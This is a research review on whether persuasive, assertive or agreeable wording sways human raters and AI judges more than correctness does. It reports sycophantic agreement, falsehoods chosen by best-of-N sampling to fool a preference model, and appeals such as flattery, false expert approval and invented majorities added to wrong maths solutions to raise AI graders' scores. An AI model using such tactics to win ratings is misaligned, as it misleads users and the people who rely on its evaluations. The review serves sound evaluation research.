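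People also differ in how much they favour longer answers. Chen and colleagues estimated that the average person's weight on length was 0.23, in units of that person's own spread of ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers. These differences are hard to use in practice. When predicting which answer someone would rate higher, with around six conversations per person, the best use of personal information improved predictions by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better general model.

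The study provides little evidence about wit. None of its text measures captures humour or ornament, and its models date from late 2023. The closest evidence comes from participants' explanations of their choices, in which creativity had the lowest average score of the seven reasons. However, those explanations matched participants' impressions of an answer far better than they matched its measurable features, so someone who chose an answer for its lively wording might well have given "helpful" as the reason.

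### Agreement as a rival explanation

Readers enjoy answers that agree with them and easily find them convincing. Some of the apparent preference for persuasive or warm wording might therefore be a preference for agreement, which Sharma and colleagues found to be one of the best predictors of workers' choices.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) reused the same Anthropic data and added votes from Arena and from Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. They used a model to rate each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and to judge whether the claim deserved endorsement.

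| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% is not adjusted for other qualities, but it is close to the 56% that Sharma and colleagues gave as the most any single feature could achieve. The two studies found preferences of fairly similar size but differ on whether the preference is a fault.

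Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that agreeing with a user who is right is correct. For valid factual claims, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 14.5 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 14.2 in Arena's and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Agreement is worrying when the user is wrong. For claims about morality or personal relationships that the model judged invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in Arena's data, but only 3.4 in Anthropic's and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

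Judging whether a moral claim is invalid is difficult for a language model, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The datasets still differ strikingly, perhaps because of their settings. An Arena voter has typically stated their own opinion and is choosing between an answer that supports it and one that doesn't. Anthropic's workers played the part of a user, and Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project about people's differing values. No study here tests whether pleasing style works in the same way, but if it does, its effect would also depend on whether the judge is the person being pleased, and results from paid annotators might understate it.

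### Stories and poems

Ordinary requests produce little ornate prose, so a taste for it is better studied in fiction and verse. In 2026 Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published an experiment with six short stories, three by published authors and three that ChatGPT wrote to match them. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, more than 1,600 people each read and rated one story, which was labelled, sometimes falsely, as written by a person or by AI. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were.

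Readers also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was, and AI stories labelled as human-written were rated highest. TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi* describes two further experiments, in which 424 and 481 people each read one AI story and one human story and tried to tell which was which. They identified the AI story 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, which is about as well as guessing, or slightly worse.

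TVN24 quotes Weisberg's explanation that AI texts tend to be clearer, more direct and easier to process, while the human stories were subtler and more complex. The AI versions usually stated their main message outright instead of leaving readers to infer it from the characters' words and actions. If she is right, readers were rewarding plainness rather than fancy prose. Her explanation is plausible but untested, since the matched stories presumably differed in many ways besides directness. Three pairs of stories is also a very small sample of fiction, however many people read them.

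The evidence from poetry comes closer to showing a taste for ornament. In a 2024 experiment described in PYMNTS's *AI Verse Tops Human Poetry in Reader Study, Rattling Creative Markets*, 1,634 readers saw a mixture of poems by ChatGPT and by writers from Geoffrey Chaucer to Sylvia Plath. The AI poems scored higher for rhythm and beauty, qualities that rhetorical wording is supposed to supply. But a regular beat may also please because it is easy to follow, and Chaucer's English is over 600 years old, so ease of reading could again explain much of the preference.

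Not every comparison favours the AI. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports an earlier study which found that ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as those by human authors, and that an AI label lowered ratings. That study used a different model and different stories, so it is unclear whether the change from "nearly as good" to "better" reflects progress. Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, cites a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than books by human authors. Marketing, price and length could all explain that gap, but rating one short story highly is also different from paying for a book.

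The penalty for an AI label mostly doesn't apply when people compare AI answers, because an Arena voter knows that both come from a model. The preference for text that is easy to take in still applies. It is consistent with the preference for coherent answers in PRISM, but fits less well with the idea that judges are easily won over by ornate prose.

### Whether experts have different tastes

Evidence is mixed on whether experts are harder to win over with literary style. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) reports that experts generally preferred the writing of a model trained on individual authors' books. Tony Tulathimutte was one of the exceptions. The model could write fluent prose that some lay readers might rate highly, but it struggled to capture his style. A researcher on the project suggests that this was partly because he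 has written fewer books to train on, and partly because transgressive humour, internet slang and sharp changes of tone are hard to imitate without making them bland.

The researcher also distinguishes good writing from a particular author's voice. This distinction may explain some disagreements between experts and other readers. Both can find a passage pleasant to read, but someone who knows the author's work can notice that it doesn't sound like him, while a reader who has never heard of him can judge only its fluency.

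In the Villanova experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about literature were no better than others at spotting the AI story. People who knew AI tools well did better, and Weisberg attributed this to their recognizing habits such as frequent dashes and sentences built on "not only X but also Y". These results concern detection, and a reader can recognize a style and still like it, but they suggest that self-assessed literary knowledge gives less protection than familiarity with how models write.

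Other kinds of background seem to matter even less. Cheng and colleagues found that the preference for a less human-like tone did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. The gap between experts and crowd workers is better documented in fact-checking, where Wu and Aji's crowd workers did worst.

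## Whether a persuasive falsehood beats a plain truth with human judges

A preference for confident or lively wording does the most harm when the better-worded answer is wrong or empty. In the best-known experiment on this, *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" and introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on the mathematics of human behaviour. According to Strømsø's review of the research that followed, *Forførende entusiasme* (2016), the researchers wrote the script by taking a popular article on game theory and filling it with ambiguities, invented terms, fallacies and contradictions. The actor delivered it with lively gestures, jokes and references to unrelated subjects.

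He spoke for an hour and then took questions for half an hour. One group saw him in person, and two later groups watched a film of the lecture. Armstrong (1980) counts 55 people in the total audience, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, and writes that none of them realized the lecture was nonsense. Their ratings were very favourable. In a commentary on the experiment, Walker reports that over 90% said the lecture had stimulated their thinking. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* that nine said they had read Dr Fox's publications.

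However, the questionnaire made it easy to praise the speaker. A commenter in the online discussion *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* lists its questions, which include whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and presented his material in an interesting way. A good actor can do most of this while talking nonsense. Some listeners may also have had doubts that the ratings didn't capture. One wrote that Dr Fox had left out the last few phrases, which would have tied his ideas together.

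Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students. They tried leaving out the flattering introduction, reversing the questions so that a habit of agreeing would no longer produce praise, and showing the film to a class that had studied game theory. The students still rated Dr Fox favourably, but when asked, most said they had not learned anything.

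Accounts differ on how large that majority was. Kurtz writes that almost all the students said they had not learned from the lecture, while Strømsø, who looked at the results more closely, says that about 30% felt they had. Peer and Babad conclude that the students enjoyed the lecture without being fooled. That seems fair for most of them, but 30% is a large share to feel they had learned from a nonsensical lecture. The new question may also have raised doubts that some students would not otherwise have had.

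An overall vote between two AI answers is more like the original questionnaire than the question Peer and Babad added. A person can vote for the more entertaining answer without believing it, but the vote counts the same on a leaderboard or in training a preference model whether or not they believed it.

### When a lively delivery makes up for missing content

The 1973 experiment had no dull but informative lecture for comparison. John Ware, one of its three authors, helped to fill this gap with *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974). The same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. They covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, and he delivered each version once with enthusiasm and humour and once flatly. This time nobody introduced him as an expert. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test.

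| Delivery | Teaching points | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students rated the fullest lecture much higher than the others, but when it was lively, the amount of content made no significant difference to the ratings. The lively lecture with 4 teaching points had a higher average rating than the flat one with 26, though the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison comes closest to testing style against substance. Lively delivery didn't clearly beat content, but it made up for the loss of 22 teaching points.

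The two groups also had the same average test score, but a lecture with four teaching points can't have taught the answers to nine or ten questions. Guesswork and previous knowledge must account for much of the score, and Ware and Williams acknowledge that a lively lecture may have made students try harder on the test. Strømsø reports that Abrami, Leventhal and Perry analysed twelve such experiments in 1982 and found that delivery had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while the reverse was true of content.

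### Wrong answers against short or ungrammatical ones

Wu and Aji's experiment, in which judges seldom checked facts, tested answers that got things wrong rather than lectures that left things out. They chose 40 questions that needed no special expertise and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each. Some answers were correct, some had one minor factual error, and others had about three minor or three major ones. Two more kinds were factually correct but contained spelling or grammar mistakes typical of someone learning English. GPT-4 wrote each kind at about 100 words and again at about 50, and the researchers edited any answer that lacked the intended flaws.

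The minor errors were mostly made-up names and wrong numbers. The major ones were false facts and bad advice, and some were absurd. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The crowd judges were 377 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They made 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged 200 of the same comparisons. Each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were well-educated readers rather than subject specialists. The ratings below use the Elo scale, and all the answers except the last are about 100 words long.

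| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers preferred an answer with several major errors to a correct answer half as long. The 55-point gap gives the false answer an expected score of 58%, counting a tie as half a win. When both answers were about 100 words long, the correct one had an expected score of only 59% with crowd workers, compared with 83% with experts. Experts also preferred the short correct answer to the long one with several major errors, giving the correct answer an expected score of 69%.

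Wu and Aji conclude that judges favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were short or ungrammatical. The crowd's ratings support this more clearly for short answers than for ungrammatical ones. Among crowd judges, answers with major factual errors beat those with grammatical mistakes by only 10 points, close to a tie, and lost narrowly to those with spelling mistakes. Experts rated answers with one minor factual error about the same as answers with bad spelling, but they rated answers with several major errors far below those with bad grammar. The experts' ratings are rough because some kinds of answer appeared in only 28 of their comparisons.

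The experiment provides little evidence about persuasive wording, because the false answers were fluent but not written to be especially persuasive. They were also twice as long as the short answers. A short answer may leave out useful advice, so a judge who marks it down isn't necessarily responding to style. That reason doesn't apply to Floga. The simplest explanation for the crowd's ratings is that many workers were not reading closely. On the 200 comparisons that both groups judged, agreement between crowd workers and experts was 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

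Wu and Aji published the final version of their paper in January 2025, but they used a GPT-4 model from June 2023. A newer model probably makes fewer absurd mistakes, and a judge has to read more carefully to notice the ones that remain.

### How a confident tone hides mistakes

Careless reading can't fully explain why human judges miss factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether their crowd workers were paying attention by sometimes showing them an answer to a different request. The workers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, but they still missed factual errors, especially in answers with an assertive tone.

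The researchers first collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides). One group of workers marked ten types of error, and another gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and claims that contradicted the request lowered it much less. The scorers may have cared little about these errors, or they may not have noticed them.

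Workers marked the misplaced answers as less factually accurate, although putting an answer under the wrong question doesn't make its facts false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick general impression and let it influence how they judge individual faults. If so, a good first impression could make people check an answer less closely, just as a bad one makes them suspect errors.

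To test the effect of tone, the researchers added hidden instructions to the requests. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well. Another told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. The models wrote new text each time, so the number of real errors could change with the tone. To allow for this, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their findings with the workers'.

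Workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Workers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without instructions about tone, while the researchers found that they contained fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models also refused more requests when told to be cautious (24% compared with 3.5%), but the researchers excluded refusals when comparing errors.

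The experiment's main weakness is that Hosking and colleagues supplied the reference answers themselves, and they acknowledge that their judgments may be biased. They also didn't ask anyone to choose between an assertive false answer and a cautious true one. But the experiment compares tones, so it is better evidence about wording than Wu and Aji's ratings. It also tests complexity separately from confidence, and long words and technical terms did not significantly change how many factual errors the workers reported.

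An assertive tone may therefore change both terms in the earlier formula for how often a false answer wins, (1 − c) × w. It may lower c, the chance that a judge notices the error, and raise w, the chance that the better-worded answer wins when the judge doesn't. As an invented example, suppose w stays at 70% and an assertive tone lowers c from 50% to 40%. The false answer then wins 42% of the time instead of 35%, so the tone could help a falsehood even with judges who are trying to catch mistakes.

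There is also some sign that w rises. Assertiveness scores correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that people may perceive good answers as more assertive. The correlation is consistent with the earlier finding that an authoritative tone was among the best predictors of crowd workers' choices.

### Common misconceptions with a skilful defence

Sharma and colleagues tested falsehoods that were far more polished than what a model would usually produce on its first attempt. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote requests in which a user states one of them while asking for information. For each request, they used best-of-N sampling to pick the highest-scoring of 4,096 answers that agreed with the user.

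The researchers prepared two kinds of truthful answer. A bare correction only told the user that the claim was wrong, while an explained correction also gave the reasons. Five crowd workers then compared each false answer with an explained correction. They could not search the web or use other fact-checking tools, so they had to rely on what they knew and on the arguments in the answers. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the false answers did not flatter them.

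The workers usually preferred a truthful answer that gave its reasons, even over a carefully selected falsehood, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. Sharma and colleagues describe the share of choices that went to the false answer as "non-negligible".

The experiment had no baseline of plainly worded falsehoods, so it is hard to say how much of the falsehood's success came from its wording. Many people already believe these misconceptions, which may explain some of it. The selection also favoured answers that the preference model scored highly, and these could contain invented evidence as well as a pleasing tone.

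Sharma and colleagues also ran comparisons with the preference model used to train Claude 2, and its results are easy to mistake for human ones. The model favoured the false answer over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model favoured the false answer 45% of the time, even on the hardest misconceptions. It is unknown whether people would reject unexplained corrections as often, because the crowd workers judged only explained ones.

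### When both sides argue their case

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that when each side has an advocate, judges can do better as the arguments become more persuasive. If skilful wording helped falsehoods more than truths, judges should do worse.

The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and each had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, while the judge saw only their arguments. When a model quoted the story, a program marked the quotation as verified if it matched the text. In the alternative to this debate, called consultancy, the judge could question a single model that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

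| Arrangement | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|
| No arguments | 60% |
| One advocate | 78% |
| Two opposing advocates | 88% |

Even one advocate improved judges' accuracy, which is surprising because half of the advocates were defending a wrong answer. The 78% is an average over true and false cases, so judges must have rejected at least 56% of the false ones, the minimum if they accepted every true one. A fluent model that had read the story and argued for a wrong answer therefore failed to convince people more than half the time.

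Khan and colleagues measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often it won. To make debaters more persuasive, they used best-of-N sampling to pick the most convincing argument, or revised an argument after another model criticized it. They tested 20 versions against each other with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters won more often when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. When a single advocate argued without an opponent, greater persuasiveness made GPT-4-Turbo less accurate. These trends come from a model judge, and a human judge might respond less strongly to the same arguments.

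The obvious difference between the two arrangements is that a debater has an opponent, who can point out that a quotation is out of context or produce a line from the story that contradicts it. A judge who hears only one advocate has to think of these objections unaided. Verified quotations can't explain the gap between 78% and 88%, because the single advocate could use them too. The amount of text can't explain it either, since Khan and colleagues limited both arrangements to 900 words in total. But the quotations probably explain much of the improvement over having no arguments, because they give a judge reliable evidence that a liar has to work around.

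Debate also gives both sides the same model and the same help in choosing arguments, so a persuasive falsehood competes with a persuasive truth. The result supports Aristotle's view that true positions are naturally easier to argue for, but the conditions were favourable. Each answer depended on a text that both debaters could quote, and Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the correct answer. A question about a drug's long-term effects may have no such text, and the evidence on it may be mixed.

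The judges were also better prepared than most voters. Khan and colleagues recruited and trained 30 people, then kept the 21 who did best in a test phase, based on their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations.

### When wording wins

A persuasive falsehood beats a plain truth mainly when the judge doesn't check the facts, through inattention or lack of knowledge. Education helps, as Wu and Aji's experts show, but it protects people little outside their own subject. Kane and Schorow, in *Rating the lecturer*, showed a lecture modelled on Dr Fox's to medical students and to faculty from medicine, nursing, social work and law, and every group failed to identify its deliberate flaws. In Peer and Babad's study, by contrast, students who knew game theory said in conversation that the content was meaningless, though they found Dr Fox entertaining.

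Motivation may also affect how much style sways people. Strømsø describes Marsh and Ware's 1982 reanalysis of the later Doctor Fox lectures. In some of these experiments, students knew in advance that they would earn money for correct test answers. Delivery affected the ratings and test scores of students without this incentive, but only content mattered for those who had it. If this carries over to AI answers, a voter who has to act on the answer should be less swayed by style than one who is voting to pass the time.

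The evidence is less clear on whether judges resist style when asked about substance separately. Marsh and Ware found that delivery affected students' ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm and content affected their ratings of his knowledge, which suggests that people can tell the two apart. But in a 1979 experiment that Strømsø also describes, Meier and Feldhusen found that an enthusiastic delivery raised ratings on every dimension, including those unrelated to enthusiasm. In studies of AI answers, an assertive tone misled Hosking and colleagues' workers even though they were explicitly looking for factual errors, and giving separate scores did little to help Wu and Aji's crowd workers.

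Finally, judges are most likely to prefer a falsehood when the true answer gives no reasons and nobody challenges the false one. Someone comparing two AI answers usually has no opponent to point out errors and no program to verify quotations. But a language model also wrote the truthful answer and can explain it just as fluently, so judges will seldom have to choose between an eloquent falsehood and a truth stated without reasons. A truthful answer is more likely to be at a disadvantage when the evidence is uncertain and the answer is worded cautiously as a result. It then resembles the cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, which workers thought were less accurate than ordinary ones even though they contained fewer errors.

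## Whether persuasive and ornate wording sways model judges

The preference model behind Claude 2 often scored polished misconceptions above corrections that gave reasons. This counts against the expectation that style would sway model judges less than people. People miss errors mainly because they skim or don't know the subject, whereas a language model processes every word of an answer and can often produce the right answer itself. Later experiments with general-purpose models had more mixed results.

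### How much style counts in a verdict

The best-known evidence against model judges comes from a 2024 study by Feuer and colleagues, which used models that are now old. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of 500 questions in which a judge compares each model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. They asked four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five qualities, then measured how closely models' scores for each quality tracked their overall scores.

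| Quality | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The correlation for style is striking, but the one for correctness is also high. The models ranged from a very small one with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT, and a much better model usually writes better and makes fewer mistakes. The correlations therefore don't show whether a judge would pick an eloquent wrong answer over a plain correct one. The same judge also produced both sets of scores, and one general impression may have shaped its scores on several criteria, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their human annotators.

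Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style") to check the judges against something other than their own opinions. It combines 19 existing tests with known answers, totaling 152,380 items, that measure world knowledge, safety and how well a model follows instructions. They report that the judges' preferences did not correlate with any of the three.

The results were less extreme in their comparison of eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at 0.51 and 0.40 with the two collections of known-answer questions, somewhat less than the public's votes on Arena did (0.65 and 0.68). A weak correlation doesn't prove that style is the cause, because open-ended requests require skills that a knowledge test doesn't measure.

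Feuer and colleagues came closer to isolating style by damaging good answers in one way at a time. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite their top-scoring model's answers to be bland, very concise or sarcastic, and told it to keep every factual claim. In another version, the researchers themselves changed one important fact in each answer. GPT-4o mini then judged the results.

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
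|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized sarcasm about seven times as heavily as a false statement. This is evidence that style can outweigh errors, but the sarcastic answers were an extreme case, since the instructions asked for an "obnoxious and irritating" tone that few users would want. The judge may also have missed a single altered fact in a long answer. The experiment shows a judge punishing an unwelcome style, but it doesn't show that the judge rewards an attractive one or can recognize a good joke.

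### Appeals aimed at the judge

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests persuasive wording more directly, by adding it to mathematics solutions that are known to be wrong. GPT-4o wrote solutions to up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks, with deliberate mistakes in the arithmetic, the logic or the notation. A judge scored each solution from 0 to 5, first as written and then with a short appeal added.

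They tried seven kinds of appeal on 14 judges, all released by April 2025: four GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini, six of Alibaba's Qwen models and four of Meta's Llama models. The table covers the four judges whose results they analysed most closely: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each appeal has 24 cases, one for each of these judges on each of six benchmarks. The last column averages the published changes over all 24 cases, including those where the score fell.

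| Appeal | What it suggests to the judge | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It has approved similar work before | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The writer's care deserves a fair return | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Agreement suits its nature as a logical model | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
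| Flattery | It is clever enough to see the merit | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer tried hard in difficult conditions | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable to persuasion. This is true in that some appeal raised some score for each judge, but the effects are small. A rise of 3.55% on a score of 3.5 is about an eighth of a point, and appeals to pity and claims of majority support lowered scores on average. GPT-4o gave lower marks to solutions that claimed majority support on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%. GPT-4o mini raised its score in only about a quarter of its 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark.

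The judges gave the wrong solutions fairly high marks even before anyone added an appeal. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them an average of 4.1 out of 5, the two Qwen judges gave 3.5 and 3.4, and GPT-4o gave 3.0. Some of those marks may be fair, since the grading instructions also mentioned clarity, completeness and precision. But giving a faulty solution 3.5 is a much bigger problem than raising its score to 3.6 because of an appeal.

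Several of the appeals also go beyond wording. A statement that an expert has checked the solution would be good evidence if it were true. Here it was false, so a judge that believed it was misled about substance. The same goes for invented majorities and earlier verdicts. Flattery and pity are purer examples of persuasive wording because they offer no evidence of correctness, and they had little effect or backfired. Reciprocity did better, but those appeals also described the solution as careful and clear, which is close to saying that it deserves marks under the grading instructions.

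Hwang and colleagues found larger effects when they combined appeals. Appeals to consistency and identity together raised the smaller Qwen judge's scores by an average of 7.8%, compared with 2.4% for consistency alone. They also had this judge compare pairs of solutions to 100 questions. Solution A won 36% of the time, B won 41%, and 23% were ties. With a consistency appeal added to A, A won 42%, B won 40.5%, and 17.5% were ties. A's gain was about as large as the fall in ties, so the appeal seems mostly to have turned ties into wins for A.

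They then warned the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution. The warning reduced the effects of consistency and pity but did not help against identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning tended to make the bias worse, because the judge often included the appeal in its justification. However, they tested these remedies only with the smaller Qwen judge on one benchmark. No single appeal had raised the average score there by more than 1.8%, or about 0.06 points, so it is hard to tell whether the remedies work.

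### Leniency and confusion

Every solution in Hwang and colleagues' main experiment was wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether an appeal raises the scores of all solutions or only those of wrong ones. In the second case, the judge has become worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, rather than just more generous.

Suppose a judge grades 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, first without explanations and then with them. In both hypothetical outcomes below, it rejects 60 of the wrong answers without explanations but only 40 with them.

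| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 20 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| With explanations, more lenient | 40 | 9 | 1.09 | −0.80 |
| With explanations, confused | 40 | 40 | 0 | −0.25 |

The lenient judge accepts more of everything but still separates right from wrong as well as before. The confused judge is about as strict as it was at the start, but its verdicts no longer have anything to do with the truth. The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability to detect something from their readiness to say yes:

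d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and R is the share of right answers it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it is more willing to accept answers.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used this method on 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw a picture, such as a medical scan or a chart, along with a question about it and a proposed answer. The judge then rated the answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, all from GPT-5.4 mini.

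The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the accompanying explanations. One version had no explanation. In others, GPT-5.4 mini wrote an ordinary justification, a step-by-step chain of reasoning, or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
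| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

On average, the judges became more lenient. The value of c fell by about 0.4 with each kind of explanation, while d′ did not clearly change. Because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, their accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would barely notice that the judges were accepting many more wrong answers.

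Judges changed even firm verdicts when an explanation was added, accepting 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect. They accepted only 10% when the added text was generic filler, so most of the change was not random.

Leniency does little harm to a ranking if every answer benefits equally. It matters more when one model explains its answers and another doesn't, because the one that explains gains marks whether or not it is right. Leniency also inflates any score that counts how many of a model's answers a judge accepts. Explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23% of the scale when the answer and explanation formed a single text, a format closer to ordinary chat, compared with about 14% when the two were separate.

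Cai and colleagues tested remedies on ten judges that had seen persuasive arguments. Instructing the judges to decide conservatively increased rejections of wrong answers by 25%, as one would expect if they had been too lenient. Having them answer the question themselves first increased these rejections by 13%. Results varied a good deal between judges. The conservative instruction improved one by 22.7 percentage points and made another slightly worse.

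### False reasons or fine phrases

In Cai and colleagues' experiment, deliberate persuasion worked no better than an ordinary justification. Three models rated how rhetorical each of the 41 techniques was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings did not correlate with how far each technique misled the judges. Threats were rated the most rhetorical and a dense presentation of information the least, but they lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by similar amounts, 15.2 and 14.4 percentage points. Even the most rhetorical technique averaged just below 3, so the experiment doesn't show how highly ornate prose would affect judges.

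The content of the explanation mattered. Generic filler made judges slightly stricter. When the researchers attached reasoning from a different question, the judges became much stricter and rejected 30.7 percentage points more of the right answers. Specific, relevant explanations of why a wrong answer was right misled them. Suppose the tallest bar in a chart is for 2019, but an answer says 2021 because that bar "rises above its neighbours". This explanation misleads by making a false claim about the picture, not through its style.

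This is a serious problem for defending style on the grounds that persuasive answers tend to have better reasons, because the judges accepted invented reasons even though they were given the picture. But "style over substance" is the wrong name for this failure, because the judges did respond to substance and accepted too much of it without checking.

The same question arises in legal disputes, which have no answer key. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model judges, counting different settings of the same model separately, decided the cases after reading arguments by two different advocates.

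If the advocates' skill made no difference, each would win half the time, because chance decided which side it argued for. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. A value of 0.25 means that the better advocate won 75% of the time. The averages over all pairs ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. In the most lopsided pairings, its win rate ranged from 63% to over 90%. The measure can't go below zero, and with about 100 trials per pair, chance alone would produce a value of around 0.04. The lowest averages are therefore less impressive than they look.

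An advocate can win by making a better legal point or by wording the same point more attractively. To tell these apart, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. They reasoned that if content matters, the summary should narrow the gap between strong and weak advocates. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

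They then had a model argue against itself, with the summary on one side only. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. The weaker advocate, GPT-4o, gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did, perhaps because GPT-5.1 could already produce many of the arguments without it. Persuadability also tended to be higher in the American cases than in the Irish ones, and the models are probably better at American law. Suttle and Lillis take this as a further sign that judges respond to legal content, though the differences between countries were significant for only 13 of 40 combinations of judge and set-up.

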